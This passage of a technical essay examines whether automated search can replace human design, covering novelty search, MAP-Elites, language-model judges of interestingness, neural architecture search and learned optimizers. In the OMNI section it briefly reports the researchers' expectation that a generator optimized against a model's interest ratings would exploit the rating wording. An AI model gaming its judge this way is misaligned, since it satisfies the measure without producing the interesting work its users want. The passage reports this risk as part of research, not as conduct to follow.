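In the hard maze, a robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. The search that rewarded closeness to the goal kept robots that drove into the nearest dead end and discarded those that had started along the real route, because they finished further from the goal. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such a problem deceptive. Novelty search soon stopped rewarding the dead end because so many robots had finished there, and instead bred from robots that reached unfamiliar corridors. Even in the medium maze, which both methods always solved, novelty search needed about 18,000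 trials on average, while the search that rewarded closeness needed about 56,000.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), a later study by other researchers, found the same pattern after running several algorithms 100 times each on mazes of increasing difficulty. In the most deceptive maze, the search for the goal never succeeded, novelty search succeeded 48 times, and surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from what recent trends would predict, succeeded 67 times. Mazes suit these methods, though, because walls limit where a robot can go. Lehman and Stanley's two-legged robots were a harder test. Over 50 runs, the walkers from novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average and 13.7 at best, while those from a search that rewarded distance covered 2.9 metres on average and 6.8 at best.

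Novelty search seems to have struggled in the maze with missing walls because robots could easily do something new there without making progress. A robot that left the maze could stop at endless new spots in the empty area outside, and the algorithm rewarded each one even though the robot learned nothing about corridors. This supports the most obvious objection, that novelty without direction wastes computing power in a large space, but the size of the space was not the whole problem. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 points along its path instead of one, which made the space of possible behaviors much larger, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly as before. They suggested that candidates should have to meet some minimal requirement before they count as novel, as living things have to reproduce.

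Another objection is that people still choose the descriptor, much as Brooks would have predicted. In the hard maze, the search still succeeded with a very coarse descriptor, which divided the maze into only 16 squares and counted robots in the same square as identical, but it took about three times as long. When the descriptor was the distance to the goal, only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because robots in different corridors can be equally far from the goal and so counted as the same. The researchers could tell which descriptor suited a maze by looking at it. For a new drug or a new learning algorithm, it may be much less clear which differences matter.

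### Why stepping stones matter

Lehman and Stanley compare deceptive problems to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull both fingers out. To get free, the person first has to push the fingers further in. Someone who judged each movement by how far apart it left the fingers would reject this necessary step.

Stanley and Lehman turned this into a general argument in their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. The steps towards an ambitious result often don't resemble it, so a search that rewards resemblance will discard them. The more ambitious the goal, the less anyone knows about the steps, and the harder it is to write a measure that rewards them. The book therefore recommends collecting things that are new and interesting in their own right, expecting that some will turn out to be stepping stones. Stanley's group tested part of this argument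 using images that visitors to Picbreeder had bred, including a skull. They ran an automatic search that rewarded likeness to the finished picture. After 30,000 generations the results were still poor, because the skull's ancestors, which visitors had kept for other reasons, had not looked like skulls.

These experiments are good evidence that aiming straight at a goal can fail, but weaker evidence that collecting novelties will reach a chosen goal. The visitors to Picbreeder weren't trying to breed a skull, and nobody counts the images they may have wanted but failed to breed. Lehman and Stanley caution against concluding that novelty search is better than a search with an objective, and suggest combining the two. Novelty search can find a rough solution that a conventional search then refines. Another researcher compared novelty search in the maze with a search that rewarded both novelty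 and closeness to the goal. Novelty alone found solutions fastest, but the combination found more exact ones.

### Keeping the best of each kind

MAP-Elites, the best-known quality-diversity algorithm, works like a restaurant guide that lists the best place at each price in each neighbourhood. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a search for robot designs. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and some features, such as height and weight. The features define a grid in which one cell might hold tall, heavy robots and another short, light ones. Each cell keeps only the fastest robot of its kind found so far.

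```
archive = an empty grid
place some random candidates in their cells
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    parent = a random artifact from the archive
    child  = a slightly changed copy of the parent
    cell   = the cell that matches the child's features
    if the cell is empty, or the child scores higher
       than the artifact already there:
           put the child in the cell
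return the archive
```

A slow design survives as long as it is the fastest in its cell, and it is as likely as any other to become a parent. This keeps designs that may lead to better ones while still selecting for quality. It also avoids making heavy robots compete on speed with light ones, which would happen if a single score were added to novelty search. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, also keeps earlier versions in an archive and builds new ones from them.

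Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognize patterns on an artificial retina of eight pixels. The grid sorted networks by total connection cost and by how modular they were, with 512 steps for each. They compared MAP-Elites with a conventional evolutionary search, a version of novelty search that also rewards local quality, and random sampling, giving each method 20 runs and the same number of trials. MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better networks for them. It also found the best single network, even though the conventional search selected only for performance. When the researchers traced the ancestors of four of the winning networks, the lineages often passed through distant parts of the grid, as one would expect from the stepping-stone argument. They published these results as a preliminary draft and planned to repeat every experiment.

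People again choose the features, which Mouret and Clune present as an advantage. In earlier work on soft robots, searches had rarely used a stiff material resembling bone. Rewarding bone directly might have produced robots with too much of it. If the amount of bone is one dimension of the grid, a user can see the best robot for each amount. But someone has to think of bone first, and the grid can't have many dimensions, because ten features with ten steps each would require ten billion cells.

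The grid also limits how long the search can remain open-ended. The retina experiment's grid had about 262,000 cells, some of which no network could fill. Once the search has filled the rest, it can only improve on the networks it has. MAP-Elites explores a set of possibilities well when someone has laid them out in advance, but it doesn't add new kinds of possibility.

### Asking a model what is interesting

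A search can keep producing new behaviours without producing interesting ones. Lehman and Stanley point out that novelty search could continue forever in a solved maze, producing robots that stop very slightly away from where earlier ones stopped. Researchers have tried many formulas for interestingness, but searches have tended to satisfy them with trivial variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) instead used a language model to judge what is interesting, because people constantly write about what they find interesting or boring.

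The researchers first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent could practise 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that differed from these only in a number, such as collecting five pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks the agent could not do. One training program chose tasks at random. Another favoured tasks on which the agent's success rate had recently changed, a sign that it was learning. OMNI used the same rule, but also gave GPT-3 a description of the game and a list of what the agent could already do, and asked which tasks were interesting. OMNI then cut the chance of choosing a boring task to a thousandth.

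| How the program chose tasks | All tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 |

OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring tasks than the other agents did, probably because the skills carry over. The researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and GPT-3 did almost as well as a judge that had their list. This shows that a language model can recognize trivial variations, and a separate test showed the same for tasks that differ only in wording. The experiment did not test whether a model can recognize that an odd-looking result will be useful ten steps later, which is a different ability.

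In another experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks. It learned 2 when a program added random tasks and favoured those on which the agent was making progress, and none when tasks were chosen purely at random. Many of the random tasks were extremely long, so some of the gap is probably due to their difficulty rather than to how interesting they were. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), handles task archives too large for a model to read at once. For each new task, it retrieves the most similar earlier ones and asks a model whether the new one is interesting compared with them.

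Zhang and colleagues expect that a model used to judge which tasks are interesting will fail if a search optimizes against its ratings hard enough. A program trained to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting might find whatever wording gets a high rating, which would be reward hacking. They suggest updating the model regularly with ratings from people.

Researchers can directly study how closely a model's taste matches people's. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100, and gave 12 language models the same task. The models' average interest ratings accounted for between 48 and 78 per cent of the variation in people's averages. Ratings from one half of the participants accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other half's, so the best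 models did about as well as people.

The models matched people's average ratings better than the spread of those ratings. People disagree about what is interesting, and most models did not reproduce that disagreement. Mistral 7B, a small model, came closest, while GPT-5 was among the furthest away. Models also tended to treat interest and difficulty as the same thing. The squared correlation between the two ratings was 0.9 or more in reasoning models, compared with 0.47 in people. A search that used such a model as its judge might favour hard problems over promising ones and keep a narrower range of stepping stones than people with different tastes would. Pooling four models reproduced the spread of human ratings about as well as another group of people did, which suggests a simple improvement. The study covered school competition problems, which take about a minute to rate. Research ideas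 are harder to score, because their value may not be clear until someone has tried them.

### Measuring whether the novelty lasts

Researchers still disagree about whether open-endedness can be measured. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) cites Stepney and Hickinbotham's view that researchers should study the mechanisms behind open-endedness rather than simply try to quantify it. Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagree. Several papers from 2026 try to measure it anyway, and their results suggest that counting new things is not enough.

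*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) scores language models that repeatedly modify a program to improve it. Its measures include the share of changes worth keeping, the share that differ from everything the model has tried before, and the share of ideas that depart from existing knowledge. For the second measure, the researchers have to decide how finely to compare ideas, just as Lehman and Stanley had to choose a descriptor for the maze. If a model has already set a learning rate to 0.01, trying 0.02 counts as new if they compare exact values but not if they compare only which settings changed.

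New ideas may also be no better than old ones. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares agents' solutions in machine learning competitions with human submissions. The agents explored approaches unlike the human ones, and a control comparison with solutions to unrelated competitions indicated that these were real alternatives, not random departures. Yet GPT-5, a 2025 model, reached medal level in only 21 per cent of runs, and the agents did no better when they refined an unusual approach than when they abandoned it.

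*TerraLingua* (2026) looks for accumulation in a simulated society of language-model agents that leave written artifacts for one another. Two versions of the world, one with abundant resources and one that charged agents for making artifacts, had higher rates of novelty than the standard version. But their artifacts were simpler, with complexity scores of 0.63 and 0.60 against 0.68, and later artifacts built on them less. The paper concludes that open-ended cultural evolution requires novelty together with persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity. It judges that its own world meets this standard, though the evidence covers only the simulated period.

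No artificial system has been shown to innovate without limit, and no finite run could show it, because the novelty might stop after the run ends. Only a proof could establish it, and Zhu and Van Roy's proof covers only an imaginary row of switches. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a more modest test, which is whether a system's novelty continues to exceed what a fixed, finite description of the system could generate. A program with fixed rules may follow endlessly many paths through the same space of possibilities, but to pass the test it would have to change the rules that determine what it can reach next. MAP-Elites with a fixed grid would fail, as would POET with fixed terrain settings.

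Language models remove some of these fixed limits, since they can propose almost anything that can be written down, but so far they have not reliably kept producing new things when left alone. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent setting its own goals kept generating the same tasks and failed to recognize what was worth storing for later. The paper attributes this to training that rewards solving a given task once, and proposes training agents to explore. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) studied agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where posts tended to become more alike in meaning. The researchers interviewed and surveyed the people who ran the agents. Those whose agents stayed most original had wanted originality from the start, while the owner of one of the more repetitive agents cared little what it posted as long as it collected points. The survey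 covered only 53 pairs of people and agents, and people who value novelty may differ in other ways, such as how much time they spend on their agents. But the finding is consistent with Picbreeder, where people chose the variations that interested them from those the software produced.

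## Searching for network architectures

Clune's strongest recent evidence in 2019 came from architecture search. Search programs had just beaten human designs on two image recognition tests for which "armies of human scientists," in Clune's words, had already optimized architectures. He thought it reasonable to assume that search would replace hand design over the following years and decades. Searching took a lot of computing power, but so had training deep networks in 2010, and he expected computers to become powerful enough to make search practical.

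### One candidate's path through a search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides architecture search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program may propose. The search method decides which of them to try next. The evaluation method estimates how good each design is, either by training it fully or by using a shortcut that takes less computation.

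In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a small neural network, called the controller, to search for architectures. One of its tasks was to design networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

A candidate begins as a list of choices. For each layer, the controller picks a filter height and width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64), and the earlier layers that feed into it. The program builds this network, trains it with 50 passes through 45,000 photographs, and tests it on another 5,000. Suppose the network labels 92 per cent of those correctly. The program cubes the accuracy, which stretches the differences between good candidates, and treats the result as a reward R. It then adjusts the controller:

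```
change to the controller ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(candidate)
```

P is the probability that the controller assigned to this list of choices, b is a running average of earlier results, and the gradient is the direction that increases P. If the candidate did better than average, the controller becomes more likely to make similar choices. The program keeps only the best candidate of the whole search. Zoph and Le trained 800 candidates at a time, each on its own graphics processor (GPU).

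### Early successes and their cost

Zoph and Le took the best of 12,800 candidate networks, tuned its training settings and measured an error of 3.65 per cent on CIFAR-10. This was between the errors of two versions of DenseNet, a hand-designed network, which were 3.74 and 3.46 per cent. The search had produced a network with an error of 4.47 per cent, and the researchers reduced this to 3.65 by adding 40 filters to every layer themselves.

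In a second experiment, the controller designed the repeating unit of a language model, which was usually an LSTM. Researchers score such models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model with the new unit reached 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best previous model. The controller also found better designs than random search did. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, the work took 800 GPUs two weeks, or about 11,000 GPU-days.

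The ImageNet result that Clune cited came from an evolutionary algorithm, described in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018). ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. People had fixed the overall plan of the networks, a stack of repeated modules called cells. The program designed only the inside of two kinds of cell, choosing from a short list of common operations and deciding how to connect them. It kept a population of 100 networks. At each step it drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate, changed one operation or connection in the copy, and trained it. It then removed the oldest network in the population, regardless of its accuracy. A design that had scored well by luck would therefore disappear unless its descendants also trained well.

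Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs over about seven days. The search used CIFAR-10, and the researchers then enlarged the winner, AmoebaNet-A, for ImageNet. It classified 82.8 per cent of the test images correctly, against 81.5 per cent for the best hand-designed network in their comparison, which was slightly smaller. They reached a record 83.9 per cent by making AmoebaNet-A more than five times larger by hand. The cells worked on a dataset they had not been selected for, which is good evidence for the design. The lead over hand-designed networks is less certain, because the scores for those networks came from other papers with their own training methods. The researchers compared search methods more carefully. Over five runs each, evolution and a controller like Zoph and Le's reached similar accuracy, and both beat random search.

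### The random-search baseline

Li and Talwalkar asked how much of this success random search, a much simpler method, could match. Several newer methods had cut the computation for a search to a few GPU-days, but their inventors had compared them with very weak versions of random search. One team had tried a single random design and another had tried 8 or 24. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computation as DARTS used. DARTS, a leading method, blends all the possible operations and adjusts the blend through training.

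They tested two versions. One stops training unpromising candidates early, which let them try more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10. The other trains one large network that contains every candidate, so each candidate can use that network's weights instead of being trained separately.

| How the network was found | CIFAR-10 error | Weights | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 2.55% | 2.8 million | 3,150 |
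| Trained controller (NASNet-A) | 2.65% | 3.3 million | 2,000 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 3.3 million | 10 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 4.3 million | 9.7 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 2.2 million | 9 |
| Earlier random-search baseline | 3.29% | 3.2 million | 4 |
| By hand (Shake-Shake) | 2.56% | 26.2 million | none |

DARTS still beat random search, but by much less than its inventors' baseline had suggested. After five more runs, random search with shared weights had an average error of 2.92 per cent over all six, so the run in the table was better than average. On the language task, two runs of random search reached perplexities of 55.5 and 56.5, on either side of the 55.9 that Li and Talwalkar got from DARTS. The two searches that used the most computing had the lowest errors among the small networks, but they also used a different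 search space, so the table can't show whether the extra computing was responsible.

Better training techniques had meanwhile brought the hand-designed LSTM down to a perplexity of 57.3 with about 24 million weights, compared with 64.0 for Zoph and Le's unit at that size. Nobody retrained the searched unit with the newer techniques for this comparison, so the effect of better training could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better architecture.

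Judging networks after only brief training can also rank them wrongly. In one of Li and Talwalkar's tests, the best of four networks after 100 passes through the data was the worst after 600. They also found that none of 12 recent papers at leading conferences supplied everything needed to repeat the results exactly.

In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) measured how much search contributes. On five image datasets, they compared the networks found by each of eight methods with networks picked at random from the same search space and trained the same way. The searched networks did worse than the random ones in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and only one method came out ahead on all five datasets. The largest gain over random networks on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Changes to how the random networks were trained, such as adding altered copies of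 the images, training for longer and widening the layers, made a difference of more than 3 points.

The search space explains why random designs do so well. Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from the space used by DARTS, and their accuracy ranged only from 96.18 to 97.56 per cent. When the researchers replaced the available operations with a deliberately poor set, accuracy dropped by 0.18 points, which suggests that most of the accuracy came from the hand-designed arrangement of the cells. People had already removed nearly all the bad designs before the search began. Real and colleagues did find that search beats random choice, but in a space this narrow there was little left to gain.

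### The architectures that became standard

Hand-designed networks remained the standard in image recognition. ResNet, from 2015, stayed in wide use, and in 2020 researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The main exception was EfficientNet, a popular family of networks from 2019. A search found the smallest one, which researchers then enlarged using a rule they had devised themselves.

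The Transformer became the dominant architecture for language, and most later changes have been human modifications of it. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, a blog essay, describes two of them. A mixture of experts sends each word to a few specialized parts of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which uses this design, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion at a time. Hybrid models replace some of the Transformer's attention layers, which compare words, with layers that need less computation and keep a running summary, as the LSTM does. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next has three of these layers for every attention layer.

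### Language models as designers

Earlier programs could only combine parts from a list, but language models can write the code for new parts. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this ability to improve linear attention, one of the kinds of layer in hybrid models. Doubling the length of a text doubles the computation that linear attention needs, but quadruples it for ordinary attention.

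The ASI-Arch system starts from DeltaNet, a hand-designed model. In each round, a language model reads the code of a strong earlier design, summaries of four others, and relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 research papers, then writes a new layer. Checks reject the layer if it repeats an old idea or lets the network see the words it is supposed to predict. The system then trains a small version with 20 million weights and scores it. The score gives equal weight to how well the network predicts text, how well it answers test questions, and how a language model rates it on qualities such as novelty and elegance.

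ASI-Arch ran 1,773 of these experiments, and the whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. The researchers retrained about 150 designs with 340 million weights, and counted 105 as better than the existing ones at that size. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The best of the five beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average over 14 tests, nearly three times the 0.34-point lead of Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The average of all five gives a more cautious picture:

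| Model | Tests used during the search | Held-out tests | Training speed (tokens per second) | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.8% | 44.7% | 5,063 | 11.4 GB |
| Mamba2 | 56.5% | 44.6% | 4,476 | 11.3 GB |
| Five ASI-Arch designs, average | 56.5% | 45.0% | 3,916 | 18.5 GB |

The lead over DeltaNet falls from 0.77 points on the tests used during the search to 0.29 on the held-out ones. Differences this small could be partly due to chance, because the comparison reports one score per model and no margin of error. Gated DeltaNet, a human refinement of DeltaNet, scored below the original mostly because it did 6.6 points worse on one test of yes-or-no questions. The new designs also need much more memory and train more slowly. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, but DeltaNet could have trained on about 29 per cent more in the time an average ASI-Arch design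 takes. The main comparison did not include an ordinary Transformer or a random search.

Xu and colleagues also report that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, and conclude that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. But a design counted as successful if it beat a fixed baseline, so a constant success rate would produce the same linear growth even if later designs were no better than earlier ones.

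The detailed results show the risk of judging designs at a small size. The design with the highest test score at 20 million weights was middling at 340 million. The top design at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at the smaller size, and a stricter filter would have rejected it.

The designs still drew heavily on human research. When a language model classified the ideas behind them, it traced about half to the collected papers and only 10 per cent to the system's own invention. Among the 105 best designs, that last share fell to 6.6 per cent. Some rules that the system derived from its DeltaNet experiments also helped other models. They improved GLA, another hand-designed model, by 2.05 points, but Mamba2 by only 0.35.

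In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs a network and divides it into slots with interchangeable modules, and a conventional search then tests combinations of modules. The resulting networks beat published ones, including expert designs, on 11 tasks. Asking the language model for more designs brought quick gains that soon levelled off, and conventional search then improved on the best of those designs. The language model also defines the search space, which Yang and colleagues found had been people's contribution in earlier work. Weaker language models sometimes failed to produce a usable search space.

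Other projects involve more than one architecture. Research agents in *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) alter small language models to meet nine efficiency targets, and doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) presents an agent that changes a network's structure during training.

### Frontier models and the case for replacement

The leading companies disclose little about how they choose their architectures. Almost all mainstream models are still based on the Transformer, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI hiring Transformer co-inventor Noam Shazeer to lead its architecture research. Sakana AI likewise describes current progress as scaling the Transformer and adjusting established components. There seems to be no public account of a frontier model whose architecture came from automated search. This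 is weak evidence that no such model exists, because companies keep these details secret and AI agents now do a growing share of their development work.

Among these results, AmoebaNet provides the strongest evidence that search can beat human design in a fair test. It outperformed the leading human designs of its day at a similar size and also worked on images not used in the search, but those human designs had not been trained in the same way. ASI-Arch used the same training for its own architectures and the ones it compared them with, but its advantage was small, shrank on held-out tests and required more compute to run. Neither comparison counted the compute used for the search.

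Search can therefore improve an architecture once people have supplied a good starting point, and language models are beginning to supply part of that starting point. Search has not replaced hand design the way learned features replaced HOG and SIFT. Clune's forecast may still come true, but the trend has not yet reached architecture, so architecture can't be counted as evidence that the trend will continue. It would become evidence if a searched design beat a well-tuned Transformer at the scale of a frontier model.

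## Learning the learning algorithm

Clune's second pillar is the learning algorithm, the rule that changes a network's weights during training. Researchers have automated its design by training a small neural network to act as the rule, searching for a short program that implements it, or asking a language model to write one.

### Training inside training

An ordinary training run repeats one loop. Each step moves the weights against the gradient, which measures how fast the error rises as each weight increases. Meta-learning adds an outer loop that adjusts the rule for these steps. In the notation of Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, slightly simplified:

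```
Inner loop:  w(t+1) = w(t) − U(g(t); θ)       repeated N times
Outer loop:  θ ← θ − β × dM/dθ
             M(θ) = average loss of w(N) over many tasks
```

Here w stands for the model's weights, g for the gradient, U for the update rule, θ for the rule's parameters and β for the step size of the outer loop. In the simplest hand-designed rule, U multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size, so θ is a single number. In a learned optimizer, U is a small neural network and θ is the network's weights. Researchers call the outer loop meta-training.

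A model with one weight is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose its loss is w², so the gradient is 2w, and the rule has one parameter, the step size η. Each inner step multiplies the weight by 1 − 2η. Let the inner loop start at w = 1 and take two steps, and let β be 0.05.

```
Inner loop with η = 0.1:    w = 1 → 0.8 → 0.64
                            final loss = 0.64² = 0.410
For any η:                  M(η) = (1 − 2η)⁴
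Slope at η = 0.1:           −8 × (1 − 0.2)³ = −4.096
Outer step:                 η ← 0.1 + 0.05 × 4.096 = 0.305
Inner loop with η = 0.305:  w = 1 → 0.390 → 0.152
                            final loss = 0.023
```

One outer step has cut the final loss to about an eighteenth of its previous value. Further steps would bring η closer to 0.5, where the first inner step lands exactly on the minimum. But a step size of 0.5 is ideal only for this task. If the loss were 5w², each step would multiply the weight by −4, so it would go from 1 to −4 to 16 and keep growing in magnitude.

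When the rule is a neural network and the inner loop has thousands of steps, calculating the slope exactly tends to be unstable. Metz and colleagues estimated it by changing θ slightly in opposite directions and comparing the final losses. In the example, step sizes of 0.09 and 0.11 give losses of 0.452 and 0.370, so the estimated slope is about −4.10. This is close to the true value, but each estimate requires complete training runs.

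### VeLO and its limits

The standard hand-designed rule is Adam. It keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This makes step sizes more similar for weights with large and small gradients. AdamW, the usual version, also pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

VeLO, which Metz and colleagues built at Google, was the largest attempt to replace hand-designed optimizers with a learned one. A tiny network with two layers of four neurons calculates the change to each of the model's weights. A larger network, an LSTM, sets the weights of these tiny networks separately for each block of the model. It receives the model's loss and how much of the run remains as inputs, so it can learn when to take smaller steps. Meta-training covered many kinds of model, including image classifiers,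 language models and other learned optimizers. It took about four weeks on up to 4,000 TPUs, Google's AI chips. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, put the total computation at about ten times that used to train GPT-3.

VeLO beat Adam on all 83 small test tasks, although Metz and colleagues had tuned Adam's step size for each task and left VeLO untuned. On about half the tasks, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. VeLO also beat a more flexible relative of Adam on over 85 per cent of the tasks, even after the researchers had tried 1,000 settings of that optimizer on each task. However, the test tasks resembled those used in meta-training.

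VeLO did worse on models with more than about 500 million weights. Few of its training tasks had used models even a twentieth of that size. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer. It also fell behind on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

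An independent test by Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, was less favourable still. It compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at their default settings on four larger tasks. After a fixed number of steps, VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of them. On the image recognition task, its training loss was 0.105, against 0.047 for Adam, although it had the lowest loss on images held back from training. The user must also set the expected number of steps for VeLO, and this affected its results. When set for 75 per cent of the allowed time, it reached the training target on an advertising task but missed it on a molecular one. When set for the full time, the results were reversed.

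In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain why long runs are particularly difficult for learned optimizers. Every inner step starts from the result of the previous one, so errors accumulate. If each step enlarged an error by 1 per cent, the error would grow 2.7-fold in 100 steps but more than 400-million-fold in 2,000. Most meta-training also restarts each inner run from random weights. The optimizer is therefore trained far more on the early part of a run, which it soon handles well, than on the later part, where it tends to fail.

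### Lion and Muon

A short program is easier to inspect than a neural network. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for an optimizer in this form using the evolutionary method behind AmoebaNet. They started from AdamW, written as a few lines of code. The search inserted, deleted or altered one line at a time, choosing from 45 mathematical functions, and scored each program by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes. Starting from AdamW mattered, because a random search through 2 million programs found nothing that performed nearly as well.

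The search took about 3,000 TPU-days and risked overfitting to its small tasks. In some runs, programs kept improving on these tasks while getting worse on tasks about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks and simplified the winner by hand, removing an arcsine among other things. They named the result Lion:

```
update   = sign(0.9 × momentum + 0.1 × gradient)
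momentum = 0.99 × momentum + 0.01 × gradient
weight   = weight − step size × (update + decay × weight)
```

Lion's momentum is a running average of past gradients. The sign function keeps only the direction of the update, so every weight moves by the same amount before weight decay. The search found this rule through a small change to AdamW, dividing the average gradient by the square root of its own square, which leaves only +1 or −1. Lion also saves memory by storing one running average per weight instead of AdamW's two.

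Lion raised the accuracy of Vision Transformers on ImageNet by up to 2 per cent and reduced the compute needed for one kind of image pre-training to as little as a fifth. In language modelling it performed similarly to AdamW or better. The difference was not statistically significant on some large language and image-text datasets, and Lion's advantage shrank with small batches. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers (2025)* describes a separate evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates. The search tested its candidates on runs of only 500 steps.

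People designed Muon, the strongest recent challenger to AdamW. Adam and Lion treat every weight separately, but most weights in a Transformer belong to large matrices. Muon takes the momentum for a whole matrix and separates it into independent directions, each with a strength:

```
momentum     = A × S × Bᵀ     (S holds the strengths)
Muon update ≈ A × Bᵀ          (every strength becomes about 1)
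```

If three directions in an update have strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1, the strongest would normally dominate the step. Muon gives them roughly equal weight, so the model also learns from the rarer ones. It uses a fast approximation because separating the matrix exactly at every step would be slow. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that models trained with it learn over 30 per cent more efficiently from the same data than models trained with AdamW.

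The gain held up in much larger models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion weights, and Muon and SOAP, another hand-designed optimizer, consistently beat AdamW. Both also stayed efficient with up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per step, whereas AdamW got worse. Human designers were therefore still finding substantial improvements after Lion and VeLO, although the comparison didn't include Lion, the best program found by search, which might have done as well.

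### Smaller learned optimizers

Newer learned optimizers leave more of the work to people. Moudgil and colleagues built Celo in 2025. It learned both the update and the schedule of step sizes, but it did not carry over to large tasks. Its 2026 successor, Celo2, learns only the update. It scales the network's output to a standard size and lets the user choose the step size, which is the number that failed to carry over in the one-weight example. Celo2 also applies Muon's step to matrices and uses AdamW for the remaining weights.

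Meta-training the learned optimizer took 4.5 GPU-hours and used four image datasets shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The optimizer then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its practice models, and beat both VeLO and a tuned AdamW. A version without Muon's step or AdamW was also stable on a smaller language model, though it performed worse. The learned network therefore contributes to the result, but the best version still depends partly on a hand-designed method.

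Huang and colleagues changed the meta-training instead. Their method, ELO, saves the inner run at its lowest loss and, 80 per cent of the time, starts the next run from a saved point, so the rule gets more practice at the later part of training. To keep this stable, the rule first imitates a hand-designed expert, such as AdamW or Muon, and gradually switches to reducing the task's loss:

```
outer loss = (1 − α) × difference from the expert + α × task loss
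             α rises from 0 to 1 during meta-training
```

Again they used only tiny images and less than seven GPU-hours. They then tested the rules on full-sized image recognition:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 accuracy on ImageNet | Vision Transformer accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, tuned | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Small learned network, usual meta-training | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| The same network with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
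| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

ELO more than doubled the small network's accuracy on the Vision Transformer. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from the meta-training rather than the network. The learned optimizers performed best with more heavily altered training images than AdamW did, and the table omits Muon. On language models, Celo2 with ELO beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon won at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest larger-scale meta-training, which they did not have the resources for.

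Another learned optimizer, described in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History (2026)*, needed 0.87 GPU-hours of meta-training and could train a model with 85 million weights. In one of the paper's comparisons, finding good settings for AdamW took 7.52 GPU-hours. Meta-training takes so little compute here that it hardly matters. A company planning a very large run would worry more that an unfamiliar optimizer might fail halfway through.

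### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

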